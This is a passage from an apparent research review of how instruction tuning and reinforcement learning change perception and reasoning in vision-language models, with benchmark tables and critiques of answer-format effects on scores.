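In *ChartProbe* (August 2026), Khoshnoodi and Bargal fine-tuned three released, already instruction-tuned vision-language models on simple questions about 1,000 bar charts. Perception questions covered what was visible without reading values, such as the number of bars. Grounding questions required matching a bar with its label or value, which also counts as perception in the broader sense of extracting facts from an image. Simple reasoning questions required one operation, such as a sum or a ranking. Training on one skill included no questions about the others, and the vision encoder stayed frozen.

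The models then answered harder, "complex" questions that combined several steps. None of the training sets included this type of question. The questions covered new bar charts, pie charts and CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes of simple shapes. In the results for InternVL-3.5-8B below, the first three score columns are for simple questions about new bar charts, and the last three are for complex questions.

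| Extra training | Perception | Grounding | Simple reasoning | Complex: bar | Complex: pie | Complex: CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8 | 52.1 | 53.5 | 24.0 | 26.0 | 48.0 |
| Perception | 85.9 | 55.6 | 49.0 | 36.7 | 40.9 | 64.5 |
| Grounding | 42.3 | 71.6 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 39.4 | 67.1 |
| Simple reasoning | 46.2 | 53.8 | 68.4 | 36.6 | 39.5 | 64.5 |
| Perception and grounding | 85.2 | 66.7 | 43.4 | 28.5 | 34.6 | 62.4 |

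Khoshnoodi and Bargal argue that models often fail complex questions because their underlying skills are weak, and that training those skills repairs the failures. The InternVL results fit that explanation poorly. Perception training raised the perception score by 49 points and grounding training by less than 6, yet scores on complex bar-chart questions were almost identical. Simple-reasoning scores fell by 18 points after grounding training and rose by 15 after simple-reasoning training, but complex-question scores were again about the same. Training on perception and grounding together gave high scores on both skills but a much smaller gain on complex bar-chart questions than single-skill training did. The gain was still smaller when the combined training set was no larger than the others. Most of the gain from single-skill training probably came from something all three kinds had in common.

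The likeliest candidate is the answer format. All the training sets taught the models to give short answers, and the scoring of complex questions rewards brevity. The percentages for these questions are not shares of correct answers. They are average text similarities between the model's answer $a$ and the reference $b$, calculated with a program called RapidFuzz, whose standard ratio is

$$s(a, b) = \frac{2L(a, b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

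where $|a|$ and $|b|$ are the lengths in characters and $L$ is the length of the longest sequence of characters that occurs in both in the same order. If the reference is "30", the correct reply "Sales rose by 30 units" scores 17%, while the wrong reply "20" scores 50%. A program first tries to extract the answer from the reply, which may remove some of the extra words, but Khoshnoodi and Bargal report that many replies still contained a sentence or a reasoning trace where a single word was expected.

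The paper also includes three full examples comparing replies before and after perception training. On the CLEVR scene, the program marked four of InternVL's answers wrong because they were in free text, though their content was right. On a pie chart, Qwen3.5-9B worked out the correct country and margin for the complex question but ran out of space before giving a final answer. At least one error was a misreading that the training corrected, in which InternVL described a fluctuating series of bars as a decrease. Three examples are too few to show how common each type of error was.

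The scores on simple CLEVR questions also suggest that some of the improvement comes from learning the answer format. Before the extra training, InternVL scored 86.1% on perception but only 13.6% on simple reasoning, such as whether there are more large objects than small ones. Guessing should score higher than 13.6% on questions with two possible answers. Perception training on bar charts then raised simple reasoning to 80.1%, while perception rose by only 4.5 points. Khoshnoodi and Bargal present large gains of this kind as evidence that skills transfer beyond charts, but a model that had learned to reply "yes" instead of writing a paragraph would show the same gain.

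### Do the other models and image types change this interpretation?

The three single-skill versions of InternVL differed by 0.2 points on complex bar-chart questions, 1.5 on pie charts and 2.6 on CLEVR. These larger differences are still small compared with gains of 13 to 19 points, so they hardly weaken the case for a shared effect. Qwen3.5-9B is a harder test, because its gains depended much more on the type of training:

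| Extra training | Complex: bar | Complex: pie | Complex: CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 9.0 | 20.2 |
| Perception | +9.0 | +16.8 | +22.4 |
| Grounding | +4.7 | +9.1 | +12.1 |
| Simple reasoning | +14.6 | +19.8 | +22.1 |
| Perception and grounding | +19.5 | +27.6 | +37.0 |

A single format effect of fixed size can't explain these differences. However, grounding training broadly helped least and the combination helped most for all three image types. If training repaired specific skills, the most useful skill would probably depend more on whether the image was a bar chart or a scene of coloured blocks. The training sets may instead have differed in how well they stopped Qwen from writing long, unfinished replies. For example, grounding questions often ask for coordinates or values, which are unlike many of the answers that complex questions need. Nobody has measured how many of Qwen's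 replies were unfinished after each kind of training, so a real difference in skills remains possible.

Learning the format was not enough to make LLaVA-1.6 much better at complex questions about bar charts. Before perception training, it scored 0.3% on the perception questions about these charts. Half of the perception question types have only two possible answers, so a model that guessed in the right form would score about 25% if all types were equally common. A score this far below guessing suggests that LLaVA was mostly failing to answer in a form that could be marked, although Khoshnoodi and Bargal conclude that it could not read the charts. Perception training raised the perception score to 71.6%, but the score on complex bar-chart questions rose by only 4.9 points, presumably because LLaVA could not solve most of them in any format.

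The best evidence for an effect beyond format comes from ChartQA, where InternVL already scored 76.9% on bar-chart questions and so had less to gain from shorter answers. Training on perception raised that score by 6.8 points and training on simple reasoning by 6.3, but training on grounding raised it by only 0.3. On pie charts, the gains were 11.1 points for perception, 12.8 for simple reasoning and 6.1 for grounding. Perception and simple reasoning may therefore have improved somewhat.

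Khoshnoodi and Bargal used the same fine-tuning format for every training set so that differences between the trained models would reflect the skills being trained. The comparison with the untrained model still doesn't control for format. Adding a training set of short answers to questions unrelated to charts would control for it, as would using a judge that accepts correct answers in any wording.

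### Two diagnostics that could be applied to images

*How2Everything* (Chang, Lo and colleagues, 2026) describes two other ways to detect format learning. The researchers trained text models to write instructions for practical tasks, such as cooking a dish, and wanted to know whether higher scores reflected better instructions or only the expected layout.

The first diagnostic fixes the post-training and varies the pre-training checkpoint. If post-training teaches only a format, a checkpoint from early in pre-training should gain about as much as a late one. Chang and colleagues applied supervised tuning and then reinforcement learning to checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. Supervised tuning added between 3.4 and 5.4 points at every checkpoint. Reinforcement learning added 3.6 points when pre-training was 10% complete and 20.3 points when it was finished. By this test, the gain from supervised tuning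 looks like format learning, while the gain from reinforcement learning depends on what the model learned in pre-training.

A developer could apply the same instruction tuning to checkpoints from several points in a vision-language model's pre-training. The results would be hard to interpret from scores alone, because the gain from learning the format can also grow with the model's ability. The score is the share of answers that are readable multiplied by the accuracy of those answers, so raising the readable share from 60% to 90% adds 3 points if 10% of readable answers are correct, but 24 points if 80% are. The developer would therefore have to record the readable share at each checkpoint as well as the score.

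The second diagnostic keeps the starting model the same and restricts the topics in the training data. If a model trained only on cooking instructions improves just as much on legal ones, it has probably learned the layout. For images, a researcher could tune a model only on photographs, using the answer formats of a chart test, and measure how much its chart score rises.

Khoshnoodi and Bargal ran a similar experiment, training on bar charts and testing on pie charts and CLEVR scenes. InternVL's scores on complex questions rose at least as much on the unfamiliar images as on bar charts. They take this broad transfer as a sign of a general visual skill, but Chang and colleagues would take it as a sign of format learning. Grading the same replies with a judge that accepts correct answers in any wording would help decide between these explanations.

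## Training experiments that add or remove perception and reasoning data

When a score rises after tuning, any part of the tuning data could be responsible. Researchers can narrow this down by leaving out one kind of example, retraining the model and checking which scores fall. The strongest evidence that instruction tuning builds perception comes from one such experiment.

### Removing perception examples

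*Learning to See Before Seeing* (Han, Tong and colleagues, 2025) studied how much a language model learns about the visual world from text alone. The researchers pre-trained language models on text mixtures they controlled. The models usually had 3 billion parameters and were trained on 30 billion tokens. The researchers then turned each into a vision-language model with a recipe much like LLaVA's. They trained the connector alone on 1 million image-caption pairs, then tuned the model on 3.5 million instructions, about 2 million of them with images.

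For the removal experiment, they had a 7-billion-parameter vision-language model sort 5 million image instructions into three groups: 1.8 million perception examples, 0.6 million reasoning examples and 2.6 million others. They trained five versions of the model, cutting the perception and reasoning examples to half and then to none while leaving the other examples alone. They tested each version on 16 benchmarks in four groups:

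| Group of tests | Score with all the data | Without perception examples | Without reasoning examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text in images and charts | 17.74 | Among the largest drops | Small drop |
| General questions about photographs | 37.98 | Among the largest drops | Small drop |
| Counting, depth and spatial relations | 43.48 | Modest drop | Modest drop |
| Science, mathematics and other knowledge | 25.75 | Modest drop | Modest drop |

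Han and colleagues conclude that visual reasoning comes mainly from language pre-training, while perception depends more on instruction tuning.

Their pre-training experiments also support the claim about reasoning. They varied the share of code, mathematics and science in the pre-training text from 0% to 100%, and visual scores rose steadily until that share reached about 75%. Small amounts of text describing objects, colours and positions helped, but the benefit soon levelled off. When they repeated the test with three vision encoders, scores on reasoning-heavy tests rose in nearly the same way, whereas scores on perception-heavy tests followed no common pattern. The instruction tuning was the same throughout, so the differences on reasoning-heavy tests must come from the pre-training text.

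Answer format is unlikely to explain much of this. The marking program looked for an option letter, then for an option's exact wording, then for that wording anywhere in the reply. Han and colleagues tried adding a "blind" instruction tuning stage before the normal one, training the model on the image instructions without the images. This stage can teach the answer format and good guessing, but not perception. It raised a 7-billion-parameter model's knowledge score from 29.0 to 31.3 but lowered its score on text and charts from 23.6 to 22.6. Learning the format early evidently did not help the model read images. However, the normal stage also teaches the format, so these small changes don't measure the full effect of format.

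### Problems with the comparison

Perception examples made up 36% of the image data and reasoning examples only 12%, so removing all the perception examples took away three times as much data. A fairer test would remove 0.6 million of each. The imbalance could explain why one removal did more damage overall, but it less easily explains why the damage was concentrated in particular tests.

The labels are also imprecise. The sorting prompt defined perception as questions that require "visual speculation or interpretation" and assigned "most standard questions including visual analysis" to the third group, so a plain question about the colour of a car could count as neither perception nor reasoning. Some perception training probably remained in every version. If so, the experiment understates how much perception depends on tuning.

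Han and colleagues plotted each drop as a share of the original score. A two-point loss is 11% of the text-and-chart score but under 5% of the spatial score, so drops on text and charts look larger. The knowledge score of 25.75 could not fall much, because many of those questions have four options and the score was already close to guessing. When the researchers asked some of these models to explain their answers, a language model judged fewer than 10% of the explanations logically sound. Removing reasoning data may do little damage to a model that hardly reasons, regardless of where reasoning ability comes from.

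The training recipe most limits which models this experiment applies to. As in LLaVA, only the small connector had learned from images before instruction tuning. The experiment is therefore good evidence about models built like LLaVA, but not about InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, which train extensively on images before that stage.

### Why small models perceive less

If the language model must learn to use the encoder's vectors, a smaller one might learn this less well. *Downscaling Intelligence* (Endo and Yeung-Levy, 2025) tested this with Qwen3 language models of four sizes, from 8 billion parameters down to 0.6 billion, all given the same vision encoder and instruction tuning. Shrinking the language model hardly affected performance on science questions, but performance fell by 48% on locating objects and by 38% on a test of judging which images look alike. Performance generally fell more on tasks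 that depended more on the image.

One experiment split the work between two models to test whether shrinking a model weakens its perception or its reasoning. A vision-language model was asked to describe the image details relevant to a question, and a text-only language model then answered from that description. Shrinking the first model from 8 billion to 0.6 billion parameters lowered accuracy by 15 percentage points on tests related to the training data and by 7 points on MMStar. The drops were often at least as large as those from shrinking the second model, even on questions meant to test reasoning. However, a small model may perceive a detail and fail to write it down, so the drops from shrinking the first model could be partly due to weaker language ability.

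Endo and Yeung-Levy suspect that instruction tuning is an inefficient way for small models to learn perception, because each task requires different details in a different form. They propose *visual extraction tuning*, which turns every task into describing the relevant parts of the image. For the sales chart, the original example might ask how much sales rose from 2021 to 2023 and give "30" as the answer. Qwen3-VL-8B, a stronger model, rewrites the question and answer as a statement that sales rose by 30 units, then describes the parts of the image relevant to that statement. The small model trains on this description, which should include the heights of the 2021 and 2023 bars.

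One experiment compared models trained to write general captions with the same models after visual extraction tuning on 382,000 examples. All of them passed their descriptions to the same 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. After the tuning, MMStar scores rose from 40.4 to 44.0 with the 0.6-billion-parameter description model and from 44.4 to 49.0 with the 1.7-billion-parameter one. Since the reasoning model was unchanged, the gains must come from more useful descriptions.

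Part of the gain might come from more training, or from copying a stronger model. Another result bears on the first explanation. Endo and Yeung-Levy trained a small model on the extraction examples alone, without earlier instruction tuning or general captions. Combined with a reasoning model that worked step by step, it averaged 78.0 on the related tests, compared with 75.0 for a captioning model trained on five times as much visual data. On MMStar, it scored 42.6 and the captioning model scored 43.0. The kind of example therefore mattered on familiar tasks, while the MMStar gains seem to also need the captions and earlier tuning. Supervised training can evidently improve what a small model extracts from an image, though ordinary instruction tuning may not be the best method.

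### What pre-training contributes

A study of fine-grained recognition, such as telling similar flowers or dog breeds apart, reaches a less favourable view of instruction tuning. Ghosh, Zhang and Schmidt (2026), in *Understanding the Fine-Grained Knowledge Capabilities of Vision-Language Models*, turned four image-classification tests into questions with five options. They chose the wrong options to be the labels that another vision model found most similar to the image. They then changed LLaVA-1.5 one part at a time, keeping LLaVA's instruction data until the last step:

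| Model | Fine-grained recognition | General visual questions |
|---|---|---|
| No caption pre-training | 52.8 | 39.3 |
| + caption pre-training of the connector | 57.9 | 41.2 |
| + stronger language model (Qwen2) | 63.0 | 48.3 |
| + stronger vision encoder | 68.0 | 49.5 |
| + language model also trained on captions | 73.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2-VL's pre-trained checkpoint, LLaVA's instruction data | 85.5 | 61.1 |
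| Qwen2-VL's pre-trained checkpoint, its own instruction data | 87.9 | 62.4 |

The largest single gain in recognition, 12.1 points, came from replacing a LLaVA-style model with Qwen2-VL's pre-trained checkpoint. Both use the same encoder and underlying language model, but Qwen2-VL was pre-trained on 1.4 trillion tokens and the LLaVA-style model on roughly 200 million. Their architectures also differ, but Ghosh and colleagues consider this less important. Replacing LLaVA's instruction data with Qwen2-VL's added only 2.4 points, so they conclude that instruction tuning matters less for recognition than the other factors.

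The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. Both Qwen2-VL versions had gone through instruction tuning, so the 2.4 points measure the difference between two sets of instructions. The gain over no instruction tuning could be larger or smaller. The first row supports the perception account. That model had no caption training, so its connector had learned nothing before instruction tuning, yet it scored 52.8%, compared with 20% for guessing. It must have learned to use the encoder's vectors during instruction tuning.

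Format probably does not explain the differences between the LLaVA-style models, because all of them consistently answered in the required form. Missing knowledge is harder to rule out, since a model may represent a flower's petals accurately and still be unable to name the species. However, the encoders often did better than the complete models. Molmo, another vision-language model, scored 68.4%, while its CLIP encoder scored 86.7% when it matched images directly with labels. The encoder therefore contains much of the necessary information, and training has to make it available to the language model.

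### When the encoder has to change

Sometimes the encoder does not supply the information in a usable form. In *Position*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) built the Turing Eye Test from images that people read easily but models find difficult. The images include words formed by the arrangement of objects, distorted three-dimensional characters, and characters hidden among coloured dots, as in colour-blindness tests. Fifteen models from 2024 and 2025 scored close to zero. Even with 32 attempts at each question, none got more than 5% right on any task.

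Gao and colleagues then fine-tuned different parts of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on these tasks. The percentages are for a single attempt:

| Part trained | Hidden words | 3D characters | Coloured dots |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Language model only | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Connector only | 0 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Vision encoder only | 86.7 | 94.0 | 87.3 |
| Encoder and connector | 82.0 | 95.3 | 99.3 |
| Everything | 90.0 | 95.3 | 77.3 |

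On these tasks, training the language model could not make up for information missing from the encoder's vectors. Models read more of the hidden words after the researchers shrank the images, so the problem was not a general inability to read. Shrinking an image has a similar effect to stepping back from it until the objects blend into letters.

Gao and colleagues also trained on more ordinary material: book covers, geometry problems and computer-generated scenes. On these images, the training loss fell in much the same way whichever part of the model they trained. The encoder's vectors probably already contain what the language model needs for such images, so training the language model to use them is enough. This would reconcile their results with LLaVA, which learned to answer questions about images while its encoder stayed frozen.

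The large gains did not carry over to held-out tasks with different visual styles. Gao and colleagues think that the encoder learned patterns specific to the training images. A high score after tuning can therefore reflect a real change in perception that is of little use elsewhere. Other experiments in this area may have the same problem, since many test a model on images similar to those it trained on.

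### Adding perception data after instruction tuning

Developers often use mostly reasoning problems when they apply reinforcement learning to instruction-tuned models. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked in *From Seeing to Thinking* whether this harms perception. They started with Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct. They trained one version of each on text-only mathematics and then on visual reasoning problems, and gave another version a short perception stage first.

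They made the perception questions from detailed captions. To find questions on which perception was the obstacle, they asked Qwen2.5-VL models each question twice, once with the image and once with the caption instead. They kept a question only if

$$\hat{A}_{\text{image}} \neq A \quad \text{and} \quad \hat{A}_{\text{caption}} = A$$

where $A$ is the correct answer and the other two symbols are the model's answers from the image and from the caption. A model that answers correctly from the caption has shown that it can handle the question once it has the facts, so its failure with the image is probably a perception error.

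The table shows four of their tests. RealWorldQA asks about everyday scenes, POPE about whether an object is present, and WeMath about visual mathematics.

| Model | Test | Starting checkpoint | Reasoning data only | Perception and reasoning data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 64.40 | 62.80 | 64.07 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 67.45 | 69.80 | 70.46 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | POPE | 86.65 | 84.97 | 86.84 |
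| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | WeMath | 30.86 | 36.86 | 38.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 70.00 | 71.67 | 73.07 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | 70.85 | 73.86 | 74.51 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | POPE | 88.11 | 87.35 | 87.88 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | WeMath | 50.86 | 56.10 | 56.10 |

Wu and colleagues call the 1.6-point fall on MMStar a "perceptual tax" on reasoning-only training and attribute the 3.0-point rise on RealWorldQA to perception data. The numbers are limited evidence for either claim.

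The 1.6-point fall on MMStar amounts to 24 more wrong answers out of 1,500, with a standard error of up to about 1.8 points. A second measurement of the same starting checkpoint gave 63.67 instead of 64.40, which would nearly halve the fall. Qwen3-VL-8B's MMStar score rose after reasoning-only training. Both models scored lower on POPE, which tests perception more directly than MMStar, although Qwen3-VL-8B lost less than a point. Reasoning-only training may weaken perception, but the effect is small and does not appear on every test.

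Reasoning-only training raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's RealWorldQA score by 2.35 points, and the perception stage added another 0.66, or five more correct answers out of 765. Averaged over three evaluation runs, the model with perception training scored 69.54, slightly below the single reported score for reasoning-only training. When Wu and colleagues added a perception stage before training on visual reasoning alone, Qwen3-VL-8B's RealWorldQA score stayed at 73.59, while its WeMath score rose from 56.1 to 58.8. The perception data may have helped more with reading mathematical diagrams than with everyday scenes.

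The name "reasoning-only" is also slightly misleading, because the researchers chose visual reasoning problems that required accurate perception as well as several steps of reasoning. The set included document questions, diagrams and computer-generated scenes. A model that misreads the images cannot reliably earn rewards on these problems, which may explain why training without a separate perception stage still improved some perception scores.

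The order of the training stages had a large effect on Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its average on four perception-oriented tests rose from 76.3 at the starting checkpoint to 77.2 when perception came first, but fell to 74.2 when visual reasoning came first and perception last. Adding perception examples evidently does not guarantee better perception. Freezing the encoder throughout made little difference to average scores, unlike in the Turing Eye Test, so most of these models' gains probably did not depend on changes to the encoder.

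Some larger gains in the same study look like changes in answer format. The starting InternVL3.5-8B scored 11.9% on the vision-only version of MathVerse, and staged training raised this to 33.8%. Both scores are far below what Wang and colleagues measured for the model after instruction tuning alone, so the low starting score more likely reflects a problem with the prompt, response length or answer extraction than a lack of ability. Training may have reduced that problem.

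### The training method matters as well

The same material can have different effects depending on the training method. *Reassessing the Role of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Yu, He and colleagues, 2025) compared supervised training with reinforcement learning on four released Qwen models. Both training sets came from the same collection of charts, diagrams, geometry and science questions, with about 50,000 worked solutions for supervised training and about 30,000 questions for reinforcement learning.

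These scores are averages over four tests of mathematics with images. GRPO is a reinforcement learning method that compares each response with its group's average, and DAPO is a variant that skips questions the model always gets right or always gets wrong.

| Model | Before | Supervised | GRPO | DAPO | Supervised, then DAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 30.3 | 33.0 | 31.4 | 31.0 | 38.0 |
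| Qwen2-VL-7B | 39.1 | 47.7 | 45.7 | 47.0 | 50.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 41.5 | 49.6 | 47.8 | 49.7 | 51.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 48.9 | 53.6 | 54.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |

Supervised training worked better for the weaker models, and reinforcement learning for the strongest. Yu and colleagues explain that a weak model may fail a question every time, which leaves reinforcement learning with no correct attempts to reward, but the model can still learn from a worked solution. Supervised training also makes later reinforcement learning more productive. Using it before DAPO raised the weakest model's result by 7 points over DAPO alone.

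The worked solutions came from Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which suggests another explanation. Both were much stronger than Qwen2-VL-2B, so it could learn more from their solutions than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which had written some of them itself. The comparison controls for where the questions came from but not for how much help each method received.

Wu and colleagues found a clearer advantage for reinforcement learning when they trained perception. When they replaced their reinforcement learning perception stage with supervised training on captions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's average fell from 77.2 to 75.7 on perception-oriented tests and from 42.3 to 37.0 on visual mathematics. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the perception average fell from 80.4 to 79.2 and the mathematics average did not change. But the reinforcement learning used questions about specific details, while the supervised training used whole captions,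 so the type of example may matter as much as the method. Endo and Yeung-Levy compared two supervised methods and also found general captions less effective than question-specific descriptions.

These studies make it risky to attribute a gain to "perception data" or "reasoning data" alone. The training questions and mathematics tests used by Yu and colleagues require both perception and reasoning, so a model that improves on the tests may be reading diagrams better, calculating better or producing complete solutions more often.

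### Speech recognition after instruction tuning

The clearest case of instruction tuning weakening perception involves sound. Ye, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure Taxonomy to Intervention*, describe a TikTok model that takes audio, images and text, built to help moderate videos and live streams. They trained the model on audio in two stages, then tuned it on instructions involving audio, images and text. They measured its transcription error rate in 18 languages on FLEURS, a speech recognition test. MMAU and MMSU are tests of question answering about audio.

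| Checkpoint | FLEURS errors | MMAU | MMSU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before instruction tuning | 29.3% | 34.2 | 19.0 |
| After instruction tuning | 34.9% | 71.0 | 51.1 |
| With continuation training, before instruction tuning | 18.0% | 52.5 | 41.0 |
| With continuation training, after instruction tuning | 33.9% | 72.4 | 51.3 |

Instruction tuning more than doubled scores on questions about audio but made transcription worse. A model can often answer a question from the general meaning of a recording or from the accompanying video, so training on correct answers does not require it to preserve every word.

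Ye and colleagues tried to prevent the loss with continuation training, in which the model is given the beginning of a recording and learns to write the words that come next. Before instruction tuning, this cut the error rate from 29.3% to 18.0%. After instruction tuning, the rate rose to 33.9%, which is higher than the original 29.3%. Some of the added errors may be due to format, since a tuned model that tidies up the speech or comments on it will produce a poor transcript even if it recognized every word.

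The gains on audio questions may not come only from better reasoning either. Continuation training contains no questions, yet it raised the MMSU score from 19.0 to 41.0. MMSU questions have four options, so 19.0 is below chance, which suggests that the earlier checkpoint often failed to give a usable answer. The result therefore fits a trade-off between perception and question answering better than one between perception and reasoning. The study has no comparable measurement for images, but a vision-language model could similarly lose the ability to transcribe a dense document while getting better at answering questions about it.

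### How the recipe and data mix explain the differences

The experiments disagree less once they are arranged by how much training on images the model had received before the change.

| Study | Earlier training on images | Change | Effect on image tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Han and colleagues | 1 million captions, connector only | Remove perception examples from instruction tuning | Largest drops on text, charts and general questions |
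| Endo and Yeung-Levy | About 1 million instructions and 950,000 captions | Add visual extraction tuning | MMStar +3.6 and +4.6 |
| Ghosh and colleagues | Qwen2-VL's pre-training on 1.4 trillion tokens | Use a different instruction set | Fine-grained recognition +2.4 |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL's pre-training on about 4 trillion tokens, then instruction tuning | Add a perception stage to reinforcement learning | MMStar +1.3, RealWorldQA +0.7 |

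The effects are not directly comparable because the tests and model sizes differ. But we would expect this pattern if a model can learn perception at any stage with suitable training, since extensive pre-training would then leave less for it to learn during instruction tuning.

Perception depends on practice with the relevant kind of image, and total training volume is only a rough measure of that practice. Qwen2.5-VL-7B could not read characters made of coloured dots after training on trillions of tokens, but it learned to from a small, specialised set of examples. Tuning might likewise greatly improve a model's perception of an unusual type of scan, even if it hardly changed the model's performance on ordinary photographs.

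The data mix also determines what a model loses. In TikTok's audio model, instruction tuning rewarded correct answers more than exact transcription, and transcription got worse. Wu and colleagues used reasoning problems that still required the model to read images, which may be why perception suffered much less. If so, the risk comes from training on questions that a model can answer without attending closely to the image or sound, whether or not the developer labels them as reasoning.

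A direct test would repeat the removal experiment on a pre-trained checkpoint of InternVL3 or Qwen3-VL, removing equal numbers of perception and reasoning examples. If the explanation is right, removing perception examples should lower performance much less than it did in Han and colleagues' models, except on kinds of images that pre-training hardly covered.

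## Tests that separate perception errors from reasoning errors

Researchers can also separate perception from reasoning during testing by changing the model's input. If a model still gets the sales question wrong when the question lists all three figures, it has a reasoning problem. If it gets the question right without the chart, its answer is not evidence of perception. Two of the most detailed tests of this kind seem to disagree about reinforcement learning, which mainly improved perception in one but helped least in the other where perception was the main obstacle.

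### Removing the image

The simplest test is the no-image control, in which researchers ask the same question with the image removed or replaced by a blank one. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) applied it to four frontier models from 2025 on six benchmarks. Without images, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy on average. On MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, GPT-5.1 answered 47.9% of questions correctly without images and 76.0% with them.

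These percentages include lucky guesses. Ye, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Same Reward, Different Skills*, correct for luck with this ratio:

$$\rho = \frac{a_{\text{blind}} - c}{a_{\text{image}} - c}$$

Here $a_{\text{blind}}$ is the accuracy without the image, $a_{\text{image}}$ is the accuracy with it, and $c$ is the accuracy from guessing. With four options per question, the correction lowers GPT-5.1's ratio on MMMU-Pro from 0.63 to 0.45. It can also change how benchmarks compare. For Qwen2.5-VL-3B, it lowers the ratio from 0.83 to 0.27 on BLINK, a test of basic visual skills, but only from 0.85 to 0.66 on the multiple-choice part of MathVerse.

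GPT-5.1 usually scored higher when Asadi and colleagues left out the image without comment than when they told it that the image was missing and asked it to guess. Telling a model that the image is missing can therefore make a control test understate how well it can score from the text alone.

Asadi and colleagues also removed every question that at least one of three models had answered correctly without the image. This removed about three quarters of MMMU-Pro and similar shares of a medical and a microscopy benchmark. Lucky guesses could explain much of that, since three models guessing independently among four options would eliminate 58% of the questions. How much the image matters depends heavily on the subject. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) reports that images raised accuracy by 1.2 points in one of ten domains and by 77.3 points in another.

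If a gain from tuning remains when the image is removed, better perception can't explain it. If the gain disappears, better perception and better reasoning are both still possible explanations, because reasoning about a chart, for example, also requires the figures in it.

Even a gain that depends on having the image may not come from learning to perceive. Ye and colleagues trained copies of Qwen2.5-VL-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning on Geometry3K, a set of geometry problems, varying only what accompanied each question. Before this training, the model scored 17.5% with images and 9.0% with a gray canvas in their place.

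| Shown with the question in training | Gain when tested with images | Gain when tested with a gray canvas |
|---|---|---|
| Real image | +23.8 | +1.9 |
| Text derived from the image | +17.1 | +2.4 |
| Nothing | +13.7 | +1.5 |
| Gray canvas | +12.5 | +1.4 |

Training on gray canvases produced about half the gain of training on real images, but only when the model was tested with real images. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the share was 78%, with a 95% interval from 64% to 92%. Answer format is unlikely to be the main reason, because the share was still about half on the questions for which the 3-billion-parameter starting checkpoint had already given a readable answer. The models trained on gray canvases probably got better at geometry and applied it to what they could already perceive.

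### MathLens: the same problem in several forms

Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, built the MathLens benchmark from 926 geometry problems whose facts were available in machine-readable form. They used these facts to generate a new diagram, a complete description in words and an average of about seven probes for each problem. The probes are two-option questions about single facts in the diagram. Each diagram has eight versions, including the original, the redrawn one and others with extra lines, a rotation or new labels. The main question leaves out everything in the diagram, so a model cannot work out the answer from the question alone.

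One problem shows a circle centred at D, with points A, B and C on it. The arc from B to C measures 170°, and the task is to find the angle CAB. An angle at the edge of a circle is half the angle at the centre that spans the same arc, so the answer is 85°.

Probes for this problem might ask which of two arcs measures 170°, or whether B or D is the centre. The text version states the same facts in words and asks for the angle CAB. A model that fails a probe has a perception problem, and one that fails the text version has a reasoning problem. One starting checkpoint made what looks like a reasoning error. It correctly took the angle at the centre to be 170°, then subtracted it from 180°, halved the result and answered 5°.

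Suppose, though, that the same model passes every probe and works out 85° from the text version. It has then done both parts of the task correctly, yet it still answers 5° when it has to work from the diagram. Chung and colleagues call this a *multimodal-specific* error. Their full scheme for wrong answers to the diagram question is:

| Probes | Text version | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Fails | Fails | Perception and reasoning |
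| Fails | Passes | Perception |
| Passes | Fails | Reasoning |
| Passes | Passes | Multimodal-specific |

The last category contains errors the other tests fail to explain, which can include missed perception errors. A model that cannot perceive two of seven facts still has a 25% chance of guessing both probes correctly. Chung and colleagues reached the same main conclusions with four-option probes, but weaker models became more biased towards particular option positions.

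### What each kind of training changed

Chung and colleagues tested released models instead of training their own. Six of their seven main model families started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, which was already instruction-tuned. Some developers then applied supervised training on text alone, others on worked solutions to problems with images, and all of them used reinforcement learning on images. Revisual-R1's reinforcement-learning step also included training on text alone. The table shows how many points each step added for five-sixths of the comparisons where the steps can be told apart.

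These are the ten steps in the six Qwen families. The other two comparisons involve a 72-billion-parameter model and GLM-4.1V, which comes from a different family.

| Training step | Model | Text version | Diagram version (95% range) | Probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, text only | Revisual-R1 | +23.4 | +6.0 (1.6 to 10.4) | +6.8 |
| Supervised, text only | OVR | +27.3 | +5.5 (1.1 to 9.9) | +9.7 |
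| Supervised, with images | R1-OneVision | −2.2 | −3.4 (−7.6 to 0.8) | −4.8 |
| Supervised, with images | Vision-R1 | −3.7 | −6.4 (−10.6 to −2.2) | −2.0 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | VL-Rethinker | +2.2 | +2.5 (−1.8 to 6.8) | +3.6 |
| Reinforcement learning alone | ShareVL-R1 | +3.2 | +2.2 (−2.1 to 6.5) | +7.4 |
| Reinforcement learning after text | Revisual-R1 | +1.5 | +6.6 (2.1 to 11.1) | +6.6 |
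| Reinforcement learning after text | OVR | +4.2 | +5.0 (0.5 to 9.5) | +3.0 |
| Reinforcement learning after images | R1-OneVision | −0.8 | +2.2 (−2.0 to 6.4) | +5.4 |
| Reinforcement learning after images | Vision-R1 | +13.4 | +9.2 (5.0 to 13.4) | +6.4 |

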